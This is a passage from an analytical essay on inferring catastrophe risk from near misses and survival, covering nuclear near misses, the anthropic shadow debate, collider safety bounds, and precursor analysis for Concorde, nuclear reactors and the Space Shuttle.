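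The assumption that r and q are independent matters even more, because without it near misses can be evidence that both are high. A government that maintains its radars badly may have many false alarms and also handle them badly. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* describes a similar problem in engineering. A safety system may fail at different rates in normal operation and in an accident, but the two rates are almost certainly correlated because the system uses the same components in both.

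In a simple example, two worlds are equally probable at the start. In the careful world, 5 percent of years bring a dangerous event and 1 percent of those events escalate. In the careless world, the figures are 20 percent and 10 percent. The starting estimate of q, the chance that an event escalates, is the average, 5.5 percent. Seventy years with ten near misses and no catastrophe are 13 times as probable in the careless world, so the estimate of q rises to 9.4 percent. The estimated annual risk rises from 1.0 to 1.9 percent, well above the supposed ceiling of 1/72. The ten peaceful endings are evidence for the careful world, but the large number of events is stronger evidence against it.

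Grilo's argument also requires a count of dangerous events that doesn't depend on how they ended, and a list of near misses leaves out any that ended in catastrophe. A hospital that lists only the patients who recovered from an infection can't work out from the list how many die of it, however long the list is. A list of nuclear near misses is evidence about q only because we also know that no other dangerous event in the period led to war. (Whether survivors could have seen any other record is a separate problem, known as anthropic shadow.)

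Incomplete lists of near misses change the forecast only slightly. If there were really 40 near-miss years and historians know of ten, the correct estimate of q is 2.4 percent instead of 8.3 percent, but the estimated annual risk rises only from 1.27 to 1.36 percent. The missing events matter more for a retrospective estimate. If the ten known events are the most alarming of the 40, 2.4 percent is an average over mostly milder events and is probably too low for the Cuban Missile Crisis.

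### Ten near misses at 25 percent each

In Rationally Speaking's *Humanity on the precipice* (2021), a podcast episode, the host Julia Galef put a related puzzle to the philosopher Toby Ord. Asked about nuclear near misses one at a time, she would have given many of them a 25 percent chance of ending in war. Taken together, those estimates make it very surprising that there was no war. With ten such events, the probability of surviving all of them is

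0.75^10 = 5.6 percent.

Galef took this as a reason to doubt her ability to assign probabilities to near misses. Ord agreed that totals like this suggest something has gone wrong. He called such estimates extremely difficult and said there had been "very little written, really, about how to do this kind of retrospective prediction".

The simplest explanation is that the estimates are too high. The 5.6 percent chance of surviving all ten events does not prove this, since it is just above the conventional 5 percent threshold, although surviving an eleventh would take it below. But if we doubt the estimates even slightly, survival can undermine them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability is only as good as the argument behind it. If the argument is much more likely to be wrong than the outcome is to happen, we should distrust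 the calculation. Suppose Galef were 90 percent confident that each event had a 25 percent chance of ending in war, and thought there was a 10 percent chance that the right figure was 2 percent. Ten survivals are 82 percent probable on the lower figure, so after them her confidence in the 25 percent figure should fall to 38 percent.

The ten events may also not have been independent. Perhaps Galef can't tell whether leaders with nuclear weapons are generally cautious, giving each event a 5 percent chance of ending in war, or generally reckless, giving it a 45 percent chance. If she finds these equally likely, 25 percent is the right estimate for any single event. But the probability of surviving all ten rises to 30 percent, because her uncertainty is about something that affects every event. Survival then makes it almost certain that leaders are cautious, and the retrospective estimate for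 each event falls to about 5 percent. Her original estimates could therefore have been reasonable given what she knew but far above the past chances.

Events can also depend on one another because people learn from them. If the first near miss had a 25 percent chance of ending in war and each later one had half the chance of the one before, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was 58 percent. In that case, Galef would have been right about only the first event.

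Another possible explanation is that the world was lucky. Outcomes with a probability of 5.6 percent happen about one time in 18. This explanation has the worst implications for the future, since a comparable event would still have a 25 percent chance of ending in war. But ten survivals are much more probable on the other explanations, so believing this one requires other evidence strong enough to outweigh that difference.

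Some of that evidence could come from testing the people who make the estimates. Researchers could give them accounts of less famous crises with the endings removed and ask how likely each was to lead to fighting. If only 2 percent of the crises they rate at 25 percent led to fighting, their estimates are too high. To detect dependence, historians would look at why each event ended peacefully. If ten events all ended peacefully because people habitually checked alarms against a second source, that would suggest a common cause, which a forecaster can rely on as long as the habit lasts. If the reasons were unrelated, and several were as accidental as the blocked stairway on B-59, luck becomes a more plausible explanation.

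### Grading near misses instead of counting them

The counting model includes only the fact that a near miss happened and did not escalate. In the revolver example, this is like knowing only that the man fired and survived. Historians can sometimes find out which safeguards failed and how many were left, which is like opening the revolver. These details are evidence about q that doesn't come from the peaceful outcome.

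Suppose a dangerous event leads to catastrophe only if two checks fail, and that we are undecided between two hypotheses:

- On the high-risk hypothesis, each check fails half the time, so q is 25 percent.
- On the low-risk hypothesis, the first check fails 10 percent of the time and the second 20 percent of the time, so q is 2 percent.

Ten events have happened, all without a catastrophe. If that is all we know, our estimate of q falls from 13.5 to 3.5 percent. But suppose investigators can also establish how often the first check failed:

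| Events in which the first check failed | Estimate of q |
|---|---|
| Not known | 3.5% |
| 0 of 10 | 2.1% |
| 2 of 10 | 3.9% |
| 3 of 10 | 9.7% |
| 4 of 10 | 19% |

Every row has the same number of near misses and the same number of catastrophes, so the estimate changes only with how far the events went before something stopped them. With four first-check failures, the estimate ends up higher than it started, despite ten survivals. Galef can also use this to test her 25 percent. If the high-risk hypothesis is true, the first check should have failed in about a third of the events that ended safely, and there is less than a 2 percent chance that it would have held in all ten.

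Analysts in the nuclear power industry can grade near misses using detailed models of each plant, but nobody has a comparable model of a government in a crisis. *The fair reward problem* (2019) describes how the nuclear analysts calculate the probability of core damage given the hazardous condition that arose, and treat a higher probability as a closer near miss.

Lundgren grades nuclear mishaps by his own judgement. He counts a mishap during an international crisis as one unit of risk, one outside a crisis as half a unit, and a false warning of a missile attack as five, because leaders have at most 15 minutes to check it. He then estimates the chance of war if nobody had corrected the mistake in time. He starts with 80 percent for the 1979 exercise tape and 20 percent for the 1995 Norwegian rocket, where the apparent attack was a single missile, then lowers both figures somewhat because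 some alarms never reach top leaders. From a total of about 100 units, he estimates a 35 percent chance that a mishap would have led to nuclear war during the Cold War.

Able Archer, one of Lundgren's near misses, has the double effect that the counting model predicts. In November 1983 Soviet leaders seem to have feared that this NATO command exercise was cover for a real attack. When Lundgren leaves it out, he counts fewer units of risk, but also fewer that passed without a mistake, so the estimated chance of a mistake per unit rises from 1.4 to 1.7 percent. The drop in units and the higher chance per unit nearly cancel, and the chance of war falls only from 35 to 33 percent.

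Leaving out Stanislav Petrov's false alarm has a much larger effect. It reduces the estimated chance of war from 35 to 15 percent, because this is the only mishap that Lundgren counts as mistaken for an attack. He counts it because the Soviet system itself had made the mistake, and Petrov corrected it only by going against procedure, without any technical grounds. Lundgren acknowledges that Petrov could also be read as just doing his job, in which case there was no mistake to count and the event looks more like evidence that the safeguards worked. More than half of the estimated risk from mishaps therefore depends on how we interpret Petrov's decision.

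## Whether survivors see a biased record

So far, this report has treated survival as ordinary evidence. But a catastrophe that kills everybody leaves nobody to record it, so anyone who looks back will find that their species has survived, whether the risk was high or low. Some researchers conclude that people who estimate such risks from their own history will underestimate them, a bias they call anthropic shadow.

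Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue for it roughly as follows:

1. Scientists often estimate how frequent a natural hazard is from traces of past events, such as craters or volcanic ash.
2. Some events are severe enough to kill all observers, or to prevent any from evolving.
3. Observers can therefore find in their past only events that were compatible with their own existence.
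4. Severe events are therefore rarer in the observers' record than in nature, and a forecast based on the record will be too low.

Nobody will ever find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit the Earth in the last million years, because such an impact would have left nobody to find it. This argument applies only to hazards that could have destroyed us or our ancestors, that are uncertain enough, and whose frequency we estimate mainly from evidence on Earth. We can largely avoid the bias for collisions with black holes, because astronomers can estimate that risk by studying the stars around us.

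### The one-event model

In their simplest model, Ćirković and colleagues consider a single catastrophe that may have happened in some past period. Their example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people 74,000 years ago. The catastrophe happens with probability P, and if it does, humanity survives with probability Q. Without it, humanity survives for certain. By Bayes' rule,

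P(catastrophe, given that we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Dividing P by this gives what they call the overconfidence parameter:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q.

Suppose P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1 for each of 1,000 planets. 500 planets have no eruption, and observers survive on all of them. The other 500 have an eruption, and observers survive on only 50. That leaves 550 planets with observers, and 50 of these, or 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. The true probability was 50 percent, which is 5.5 times as high. The formula gives the same ratio, (1 − 0.5 + 0.05) / 0.1 = 5.5.

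For a given Q, the factor rises toward 1/Q as the event becomes rarer. It is also larger for deadlier events, and grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

Selection could also make some catastrophes look more common than they are. Ćirković presented an earlier version of the model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), which discusses the asteroid that struck 65 million years ago, at the time of a mass extinction. Only an impact within a narrow range of sizes would have led to the evolution of humans. If that is right, human geologists would find such an impact in the record even if most planets like ours never have one.

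The one-event model's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that P is known. People on one of the 550 planets don't know P and are trying to estimate it from what they find.

### Why the two effects may cancel

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that having survived does not bias our estimate of a risk if we use all the evidence. He accepts that nobody can discover a past catastrophe that ended all life, and that if we knew the true rate of eruptions, we should expect survivors to have seen fewer than that rate implies. But in his view, our long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel.

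Suppose a geologist knows that her planet has been through 11 periods, each with at most one eruption, and that each eruption had a 90 percent chance of ending all life. She finds traces of exactly one eruption. She wants to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 50 percent or about 9 percent (1 in 11).

- Surviving all 11 periods is 281 times as probable if the chance is 9 percent.
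- Among planets that survive, a record with exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as probable if the chance is 50 percent, because the survivors of a high eruption rate have mostly had unusually few eruptions.

All her evidence together favours the lower figure by 281/3.9, or 72 to 1. Someone who tossed a coin 11 times and saw one head would get the same ratio when comparing a 9 percent chance of heads with a 50 percent chance. The geologist can therefore ignore how deadly the eruptions were. If she considered only the 3.9, she would neglect the base rate, the mistake Thomas finds in the argument for anthropic shadow.

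A more general model in *Anthropic Shadow* leads to the same result. It has N periods, a probability α that a disaster happens in each, and a probability β that a disaster is lethal. If every combination of α and β is equally likely beforehand, and observers survive k disasters, the posterior is proportional to

α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k.

(The printed formula multiplies by a constant when it should divide by it, but this doesn't affect the shape.) The part containing α does not depend on β, so the estimate of α is (k + 1)/(N + 2) however lethal the disasters are. The estimate of β is 1/(k + 2). These are the same formulas as those for r and q in the simple model of near misses. The shadow appears only if we treat survival as given from the start instead of counting it as evidence.

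Thomas defends the cancellation with a chain of cases. Jacob tosses a coin many times and concludes that the chance of heads is close to the frequency he has seen. He has a dog that sometimes barks at heads, but today it stays silent. The silence gives him no further evidence about the coin, because once he has counted the heads, the probability of silence depends only on that count. In the next case, eruptions on Earth take the place of heads, and eruptions that end all life there take the place of barks. Jill, who lives safely on Mars, studies the Earth's history and should reason as Jacob did. Jack lives on Earth and knows the same history. Only Jill could have found a fatal eruption in it, but they both found the same things, so Thomas thinks they should give the same estimate.

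Thomas applies this to Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who in 2019 estimated the natural extinction rate from the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed. They worried that if a species needs a long time to become able to study its own history, any species that studies its history will find a long past, however high the risk of extinction. Thomas replies that surviving that long is itself evidence of a low risk, and that we can use it as evidence because Jill obviously could.

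### What the reply assumes

The step from the coin to Jill depends on a disputed view about self-locating evidence, which is evidence about who, where or when one is. Suppose there are two possible worlds, one with 10 people and one with 100, and Jacob knows he is a person but not which person. The probability that he is Jacob is 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one. Learning his name should therefore make him favour the small world. This is a version of the doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect.

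Eruptions that can end life affect how many people there will ever be. So if Jill's confidence in an eruption matched the known chance before she learned who she was, the two might differ afterwards. Thomas thinks they should match afterwards, when she is in the normal position of knowing who she is. He sees no need to settle what she should believe before then. Another solution is the self-indication assumption, on which one's own existence is evidence for worlds with more observers. This cancels the shift towards worlds with fewer observers.

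For the last step, from Jill to Jack, Thomas assumes that someone who knew everything Jack and Jill both know, but not which of them he was, should think himself equally likely to be either, whatever the eruption rate. That seems hard to deny, since both exist on either hypothesis.

Some people still feel that we shouldn't learn anything from our own survival, because we could never have observed the alternative. Toby Crisford, whose post *Against Anthropic Shadow* made the cancellation argument before Thomas did, answers with an example. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, shoots at himself and survives. If he has learned nothing, he has no reason to prefer the same gun for a second shot. Yet a player who always switches guns has only about a one in 1,000 chance of surviving both shots, while one who keeps the same gun has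 about a 50 percent chance. Jonas Moss had defended treating survival as given in the comments on Crisford's post, but changed his mind after this example.

Rose (2024) started an online discussion of Thomas's paper under the same title, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, in which Will Howard raised a similar objection about decisions. A player draws balls from a jar, putting each one back, and dies if he draws a red one. After many safe draws, he can draw once more or accept a fixed 10 percent risk of death. If 20 percent of the balls are red, he should take the fixed risk, but he will conclude from his safe draws that he should draw again, so every survivor with such a jar makes the wrong choice. However, hardly any players with such a jar survive that long, and most survivors have safer jars and are right to draw again. Howard simulated the game, found that ordinary updating gave the best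 strategy in the cases he tried, and withdrew the objection.

The jars also show why both sides can seem right. If we fix the true risk at 20 percent, the survivors' records are all misleadingly good. But a forecaster knows only the record and has to estimate the risk from it, and for that ordinary updating gives the right answer.

### Many inhabited planets

Selection can make evidence worthless. Thomas describes David, who looks for ten people aged 100 or more who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence for the diet, because David would have found some centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people at random and they had all reached 100, that would be very good evidence.

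The strongest answer to Thomas is that we are like the centenarians. Suppose the universe has a vast number of inhabited planets, all with the same unknown eruption rate. Even if the rate is high, some of them will last as long as the Earth has, so somebody was bound to be in our position. If we think of ourselves as a random draw from all the observers who have reached our stage of history, our survival is no evidence about the rate, and the shadow applies in full. The geologist then loses her factor of 281 and keeps only the 3.9, so her evidence favours the higher rate.

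In a story with the same structure from *Anthropically blind*, a hero is summoned from elsewhere to a world that has already fought off a threat 1,079 times. If heroes can only be summoned to worlds that still exist, those successes are poor evidence that the fight is easy. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that this kind of reasoning applies to anything subject to selection, not just to observers. The important thing is therefore how the sample came about. *How to Select Observers* (2020) similarly finds that selection effects tend to arise when somebody picks a world and then a person in it, rather than picking the person directly from the set of all persons.

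Nobody deliberately put us on a planet that survived. Crisford, who considered the many-planets answer himself, thinks it depends on an arbitrary choice. The answer requires us to compare ourselves only with observers, including aliens, at the same point in history. That could mean 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after the first language. If we compare ourselves with everyone who ever lives, survival counts as evidence again.

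Lukas Finnveden gave a numerical example of this in the discussion of Thomas's paper. Suppose the risk that a planet's inhabitants die out after the first of two periods is either 50 percent or 10 percent, and we initially think these equally likely. If we find ourselves in the second period, ordinary updating lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50 to 36 percent. If there are two planets and we treat ourselves as a random draw from everyone who ever lives on either, it falls only to 39 percent, and with a huge number of planets, to 41 percent. It stays at 50 percent only if we restrict the comparison to people in the second period. Another participant, Trammell, attributed the gap between 36 and 39 percent to the doomsday argument, which raises the estimate before anyone has survived the first period. Finnveden doubts that there is a large anthropic shadow.

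Thomas seems to have the stronger argument, although philosophers haven't agreed on how to choose the comparison group. For nuclear war, we can also ask how much would change if he were wrong.

### The missing limited nuclear wars

Ćirković and colleagues deal mainly with natural hazards and don't apply their model to nuclear war. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors, who would have a record of the war. This counts against the idea, which some people suspect is true, that we have seen no nuclear war only because we wouldn't be here to discuss it if there had been one.

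Suppose there have been ten near misses, each of which could have ended in nuclear war, and that q was either 25 percent or 2 percent. Suppose also that there are many worlds like ours and that we are a random draw from everyone alive in them today, which is the assumption that most favours a shadow. How strongly the absence of war supports the lower q then depends on how deadly the wars would be. In the table, a world's population after a war is the share that survived.

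| Assumption | Chance of finding no war in the past, if q is 25% | The same, if q is 2% | Support for the lower q |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.6% | 82% | 15 to 1 |
| Selection; half of wars kill 5% of people, half kill 90% | 10% | 89% | 9 to 1 |
| Selection; every war kills 90% | 37% | 98% | 2.6 to 1 |
| Selection; every war kills everybody | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

The absence of war is uninformative only in the last row. In the second row, if q is 25 percent, 81 percent of people alive today would have a limited nuclear war in their past, and another 9 percent would have a much worse one. Selection can hide wars that kill nearly everybody, but nearly everybody survives a limited nuclear war, so even a strong selection effect doesn't help explain why we have had none since 1945.

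This test's weak point is its assumption about what share of nuclear wars would stay limited. If leaders who had used one nuclear weapon almost always went on to use thousands, the third row would be closer to the truth and our record would be weaker evidence, though it would still favour the lower q. For asteroids, Ćirković and colleagues similarly suggest estimating the frequency of the largest impacts by extrapolating from smaller craters, which selection affects less. They caution that it isn't clear what size to start from.

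People who explain the absence of war by luck and people who explain it by selection agree that q was high, so they make the same forecast. The selection explanation adds only that there were many other worlds, so somebody was bound to be this lucky. A forecaster has to decide whether q was high or low. A record of many near misses and no war supports a low q, though less strongly if selection is at work.

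The details of the near misses remain useful even to someone who gives survival no weight. In the earlier example of ten events with two checks each, selection could not have hidden four failures of the first check, and those failures would still be evidence for a high q.

### How much the Moon's survival proves

Physicists have used survival to argue that particle colliders are safe. In 1983 Hut and Rees considered whether a collider could tip empty space into a more stable state, destroying the Earth and eventually all matter as we know it. They pointed out that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years with more energy than any collider could produce. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this is no evidence of safety, because no one would survive such an event (Q is zero). If Thomas is right, however, the survival of the Earth and Moon is good evidence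 that colliders are safe.

In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom estimated this kind of risk without relying on our survival. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. According to Thomas, they conclude with 95 percent confidence that such catastrophes are on average at least 2.5 billion years apart. Simply counting our survival as evidence gives a lower bound of 4.5 billion years, so correcting for survivorship bias weakens the bound by less than a factor of two.

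The physicist Adrian Kent found a more basic problem with arguments from survival in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which examines the fear that the RHIC collider might produce strangelets, hypothetical particles that could convert all the matter they touched. If strangelets can exist, cosmic rays should also produce them when they hit the Moon, so Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to bound the risk. On their most cautious assumptions, the bound was at first about one in 10,000 over the collider's ten-year run, and they described even this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

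Kent later guessed at how they had gone wrong. If a disaster at the collider were almost certain, cosmic rays would have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be around e^−10,000, which is effectively zero. Its survival therefore seems overwhelmingly reassuring. But if the risk at the collider is one in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon falls to one, and the chance that there were none is e^−1, or 37 percent. The Moon's survival is therefore unsurprising even if the collider has a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth.

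Busza and colleagues then refined their calculation and lowered the bound to about one in 100,000, but they again set it at the risk for which the expected number of strangelets on the Moon is one. Rejecting a risk with 95 percent confidence requires an expected number of three, which raises the bound to about three in 100,000. Even at one in 100,000, the expected number of deaths is 60,000 for a world population of 6 billion. Kent argues that nobody would approve an experiment that was certain to kill even far fewer people.

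A second group of physicists, Dar and colleagues, used the observed rate of supernovae instead and got the much lower bound of 2 in 100 million. They concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as the bound allows, the collider would have a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth in that time.

After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring description of their bounds. Their revised review relies on theoretical arguments that dangerous strangelets almost certainly can't exist or form in the collider. They consider these arguments convincing even without the evidence from the Moon's survival.

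## Engineering cases where the estimates can be checked

Airliners, reactors and rockets have failed often enough for us to compare forecasts of failure with what happened, and accident investigators can usually find out how much of the problem had been recorded beforehand. We can't check risk estimates for particle colliders or the Cuban Missile Crisis in the same way, because no collider has caused a catastrophe and the crisis happened only once.

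The usual method is probabilistic risk assessment. An analyst lists the chains of failures that could end in an accident, gives each step a probability, multiplies the probabilities along each chain and adds up the results. A near miss is a chain that stopped partway, which engineers call a precursor.

### Concorde

On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a metal strip from an airliner that had left five minutes earlier. The strip cut a tyre, and the plane caught fire and crashed soon afterwards. Hellman breaks the accident into four steps: a tyre bursts, debris ruptures a fuel tank, the fuel catches fire, and the fire brings the plane down. No Concorde had crashed before, but the first two steps had happened before.

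The French investigators searched the archives of the airlines, manufacturers and regulators. Their *Concorde Accident Report* lists 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres since 1976. Twelve of these damaged the wings or tanks, and six punctured a tank. None led to a fire. In *Concorde Recommendations*, the investigators called the destruction of a tyre "not an improbable event on Concorde".

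An analyst looking at this record in 1999 could have estimated the second step of the chain fairly well, since six punctures in 57 tyre failures is 11 percent. The third step, from puncture to fire, was not well measured. Even if each puncture had a 39 percent chance of starting a fire, there would be a 5 percent chance of six punctures without a fire. With the uniform prior from the near-miss model, the estimated chance that a seventh puncture would start a fire is 1 in 8. Punctures had occurred about once every four years in the small fleet's 24 years of flying, so the analyst would have expected a fuel fire roughly every 32 years.

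She could have used a better prior than a uniform one. Hellman suggests estimating the missing steps from fuel leaks on ordinary airliners and supersonic military aircraft, then adjusting for differences in airflow and sources of ignition. He thinks this assessment might well have led to Concorde being grounded before the crash.

That may be too confident, because engineers had already studied this chain of events. On 14 June 1979 a Concorde leaving Washington lost the tread of one tyre and burst another. Debris made holes in three tanks, and fuel leaked out at 4 kilograms a second until the crew landed 24 minutes later. The manufacturer, Aérospatiale, concluded that tyre bursts were more likely and more harmful than anyone had assumed when certifying the plane. Regulators then ordered stronger wheels and tyres, a warning system for low tyre pressure and an inspection before every take-off.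 But the engineers judged from this leak that the risk of fire was limited, because the holes were small, most of the fuel would flow off the back of the wing, and nothing there was hot enough to light it. After tests in 1980, they also decided that the underside of the wings did not need protection.

The tank failed differently in 2000. The investigators ruled out a direct puncture as the cause of the main hole. They thought a piece of tyre weighing about 4.5 kilograms hit the underside of the full tank and set the fuel in motion, and that the fuel then pushed out a panel about 30 centimetres square. They could not reproduce this in tests, so the details remain uncertain. The six punctures were therefore near misses for a slightly different accident. An analyst who multiplied the steps in 1999 would still have been right to worry. But near misses can also mislead, as they did when Aérospatiale's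 engineers took the size of the 1979 leak as a guide to how bad a leak could get.

### When a precursor should raise the estimate

Suppose an accident happens only if a first safeguard fails and then a second fails. An analyst thinks the first fails once in 100 demands and the second once in 10, so she estimates the accident risk at 0.1 percent per demand. Then the first safeguard fails and the second holds. Whether this should worry her depends on how much she already knew about each safeguard.

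If her figure for the first safeguard rests on the equivalent of one failure in 100 demands, it now rises to 2 in 101. Her figure for the second, if it rests on one failure in 10, falls to 1 in 11. The estimated risk of an accident rises to

2/101 × 1/11 = 0.18 percent.

Now suppose that she knew the first safeguard much better, from 100 failures in 10,000 demands. One more failure barely changes that figure, and the estimated risk falls slightly:

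101/10,001 × 1/11 = 0.092 percent.

A precursor raises the estimated risk if it begins with a failure we knew little about, but lowers it slightly if it begins with a familiar one. By the 1990s everyone knew that Concorde's tyres burst, so another burst that did no damage was slightly reassuring about the fuel tanks. Another tank puncture was much more worrying, because there had been so few. Similarly, a nuclear crisis that ends without war raises the estimated rate of crises but lowers the estimated probability that a crisis escalates.

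The calculation assumes that the analyst's list already included the chain. A precursor that begins in a way no one had thought of is also evidence that the list is incomplete, and the calculation does not account for this.

### Giving reactor incidents a probability

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has graded precursors since 1979. According to Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, the idea came from reviewers of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first full risk assessment of commercial nuclear power. The reviewers wanted analysts to apply the study's methods to real incidents. The programme began a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania severely damaged a reactor core in March 1979.

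The law requires power plants to report failures of their safety functions, so the programme started with an unusually complete record. For the first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 closely and kept 169 as precursors. They then estimated each precursor's conditional probability, meaning how likely it had been to end in severe core damage.

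The method depends on what went wrong. In some cases there was a real disturbance and the safety systems worked. Suppose a plant loses its feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor, and the backup pumps start. If those pumps fail once in 1,000 demands, and operators could recover from that failure half the time, the conditional probability is 1 in 2,000. If one pump was already broken that day, the analysts use a higher failure probability.

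In other cases a safety system was broken but nothing happened that required it. Suppose operators find that a plant's backup pumps have been out of order for 30 days, and the plant loses feedwater about three times a year. That rate implies an average of 0.25 losses in 30 days. If the remaining systems and the operators would fail to cope one time in 50, the conditional probability is about 0.5 percent.

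The simplest way to get an accident rate is to add up the precursors' conditional probabilities, counting a real accident as 1, and divide by the years of reactor operation. For example, ten precursors at 2 percent and one at 30 percent add up to 0.5 accidents. If they occurred in 400 reactor-years, the rate is one accident in 800 reactor-years.

Minarick and Kukielka estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study had put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, 34 to 90 times lower. Severe core damage is a broader category than melting, but that can't explain the whole gap. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of Minarick and Kukielka's estimate. The 1975 fire among the control cables at Browns Ferry and the 1978 loss of many instruments at Rancho Seco also contributed heavily.

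Most of the individual failure rates agreed with the Reactor Safety Study to within a factor of 10. But errors of that size compound when an analyst multiplies several rates. If two rates are each five times too low, their product is 25 times too low. Robert Minogue, the Commission's head of research, gave another reason in a memo to a colleague, *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue 1983). He wrote that risk assessments could not yet model failures with a common cause, or subtle interactions between systems, and that these made a significant difference.

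### The industry's objection

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, assembled its own team and concluded that the precursor estimate was 30 times too high. Its objections, as Minogue summarises them, concern more than one question.

Some criticisms were about the conditional probabilities. The team argued that the analysts had used generic models instead of modeling the equipment at each plant, had included irrelevant failures, and had given operators too little credit for improvising. If this is right, both the retrospective estimate for 1969–79 and any forecast based on it should be lower.

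The team also credited the plants with improvements made after Three Mile Island and other accidents. This is reasonable in a forecast, because later reactors would have the improvements, but it makes no sense in a retrospective estimate, because the reactors of the 1970s ran without them. The third adjustment was wrong for either purpose, because the team counted the reactor-years up to 1982 but left out the precursors that had happened in the added period.

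After the reviews, the original analysts lowered their range by about a quarter, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. Risk assessments of individual plants averaged about 0.3 per 1,000. Minogue reconciled the two by leaving Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco out of the precursor data, assuming that the industry had fixed the problems at those plants.

This too is only a forecast, and probably an optimistic one. Minogue accepts that risk assessments did not model the operators' mistakes at Three Mile Island well, and that Rancho Seco was arguably a new class of accident. Even if the repairs worked perfectly, an analyst who stops counting each unexpected event once engineers have dealt with it makes no allowance for the next one.

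William Cottrell, who directed the centre that produced the 1982 report, asked in his preface whether an accident like Three Mile Island was to be expected every four years or every hundred under the conditions of early 1979. He thought the report's estimate might be two or three times too low, or as much as 100 times too high.

The next report, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, covered 1980 and 1981. Sattison gives its estimate as 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, compared with 2.3 for the earlier period, a fall by a factor of 14. Some of this fall may be due to the improvements, but the earlier figure depended mostly on three very serious incidents in 11 years. At that rate, two years would pass without one 58 percent of the time. The report acknowledges that not all of the decreases in failure rates were statistically significant.

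Later reports don't settle the matter. Sattison warns against comparing risk across them, because the analysts kept changing their models and the rules for what counted as a precursor. Minogue considered the programme most reliable for picking out incidents that deserved attention and least reliable for estimating accident rates. The analysts rely less on observation the further they go along an accident sequence. They estimated the failure rate of one important backup system from only eight events.

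### What happened to the reactors

By 2014 the world had about 15,000 reactor-years of experience and three accidents with core melting: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares this rate, 1 in 5,000 reactor-years, with the Reactor Safety Study's forecast of 1 in 20,000, which was too low by a factor of four. The paper adds that two of the three accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years, when the rate was 1 in 2,000, or 10 times the forecast.

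Three accidents are a small sample. If the estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year had been correct, the chance of at least three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would have been about 4 percent, which is low but not negligible. The comparison is also imperfect because the Reactor Safety Study was about American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. However, Fukushima counts as one accident although three reactors melted down there, and counting reactors instead of accidents would raise the rate to 1 in 3,000 per reactor-year.

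Benjamin and colleagues also sort the accidents by whether analysts had foreseen them. Only Fukushima came from a kind of risk the assessments covered. That gives one accident from known risks in 15,000 reactor-years, quite close to the forecast. The analysts of 1975 seem to have been roughly right about the risks they included, and their error came from leaving others out.

We can check the precursor estimates against the same record. As a forecast, the 1982 range of 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years would have been 8 to 23 times too high. The figure for 1980–81, about 1 in 6,000 reactor-years, would have been very close, though with so few accidents this may be a coincidence. The 1982 range could still be right about the 1970s if reactors were that dangerous before Three Mile Island and became safer because of it.

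### The Space Shuttle: the forecasts

NASA deliberately built the Space Shuttle with very few numerical risk estimates. During the Apollo programme, it had asked General Electric for a full numerical assessment of a Moon landing, and General Electric put the chance of success below 5 percent. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), NASA's administrator feared that the figure could do "irreparable harm" and ended the work. Apollo crews then landed on the Moon and returned safely six times, which would have been practically impossible if the estimate had been right. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021) argues that this success seemed to justify doing without risk assessment, and that NASA continued the practice with the Shuttle.

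It still had to produce estimates, because the Shuttle was due to launch a spacecraft carrying plutonium. The first study, by the J. H. Wiggins Company, found that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between once in 59 and once in 34 launches. The Shuttle used two solid-fuel boosters. The committee overseeing the study decided that newer technology justified a lower figure, and chose 1 in 1,000 for each booster, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. In 1983 a second study, for the Air Force, called this choice arbitrary and put the failure rate of the boosters at about 1 in 100. Benjamin and colleagues credit one of its two authors, Robert Weatherwax, with an estimate of 1 in 35 for the Shuttle as a whole. The two estimates are consistent if the 1 in 100 applies to each booster and everything else adds a little under 1 percent.

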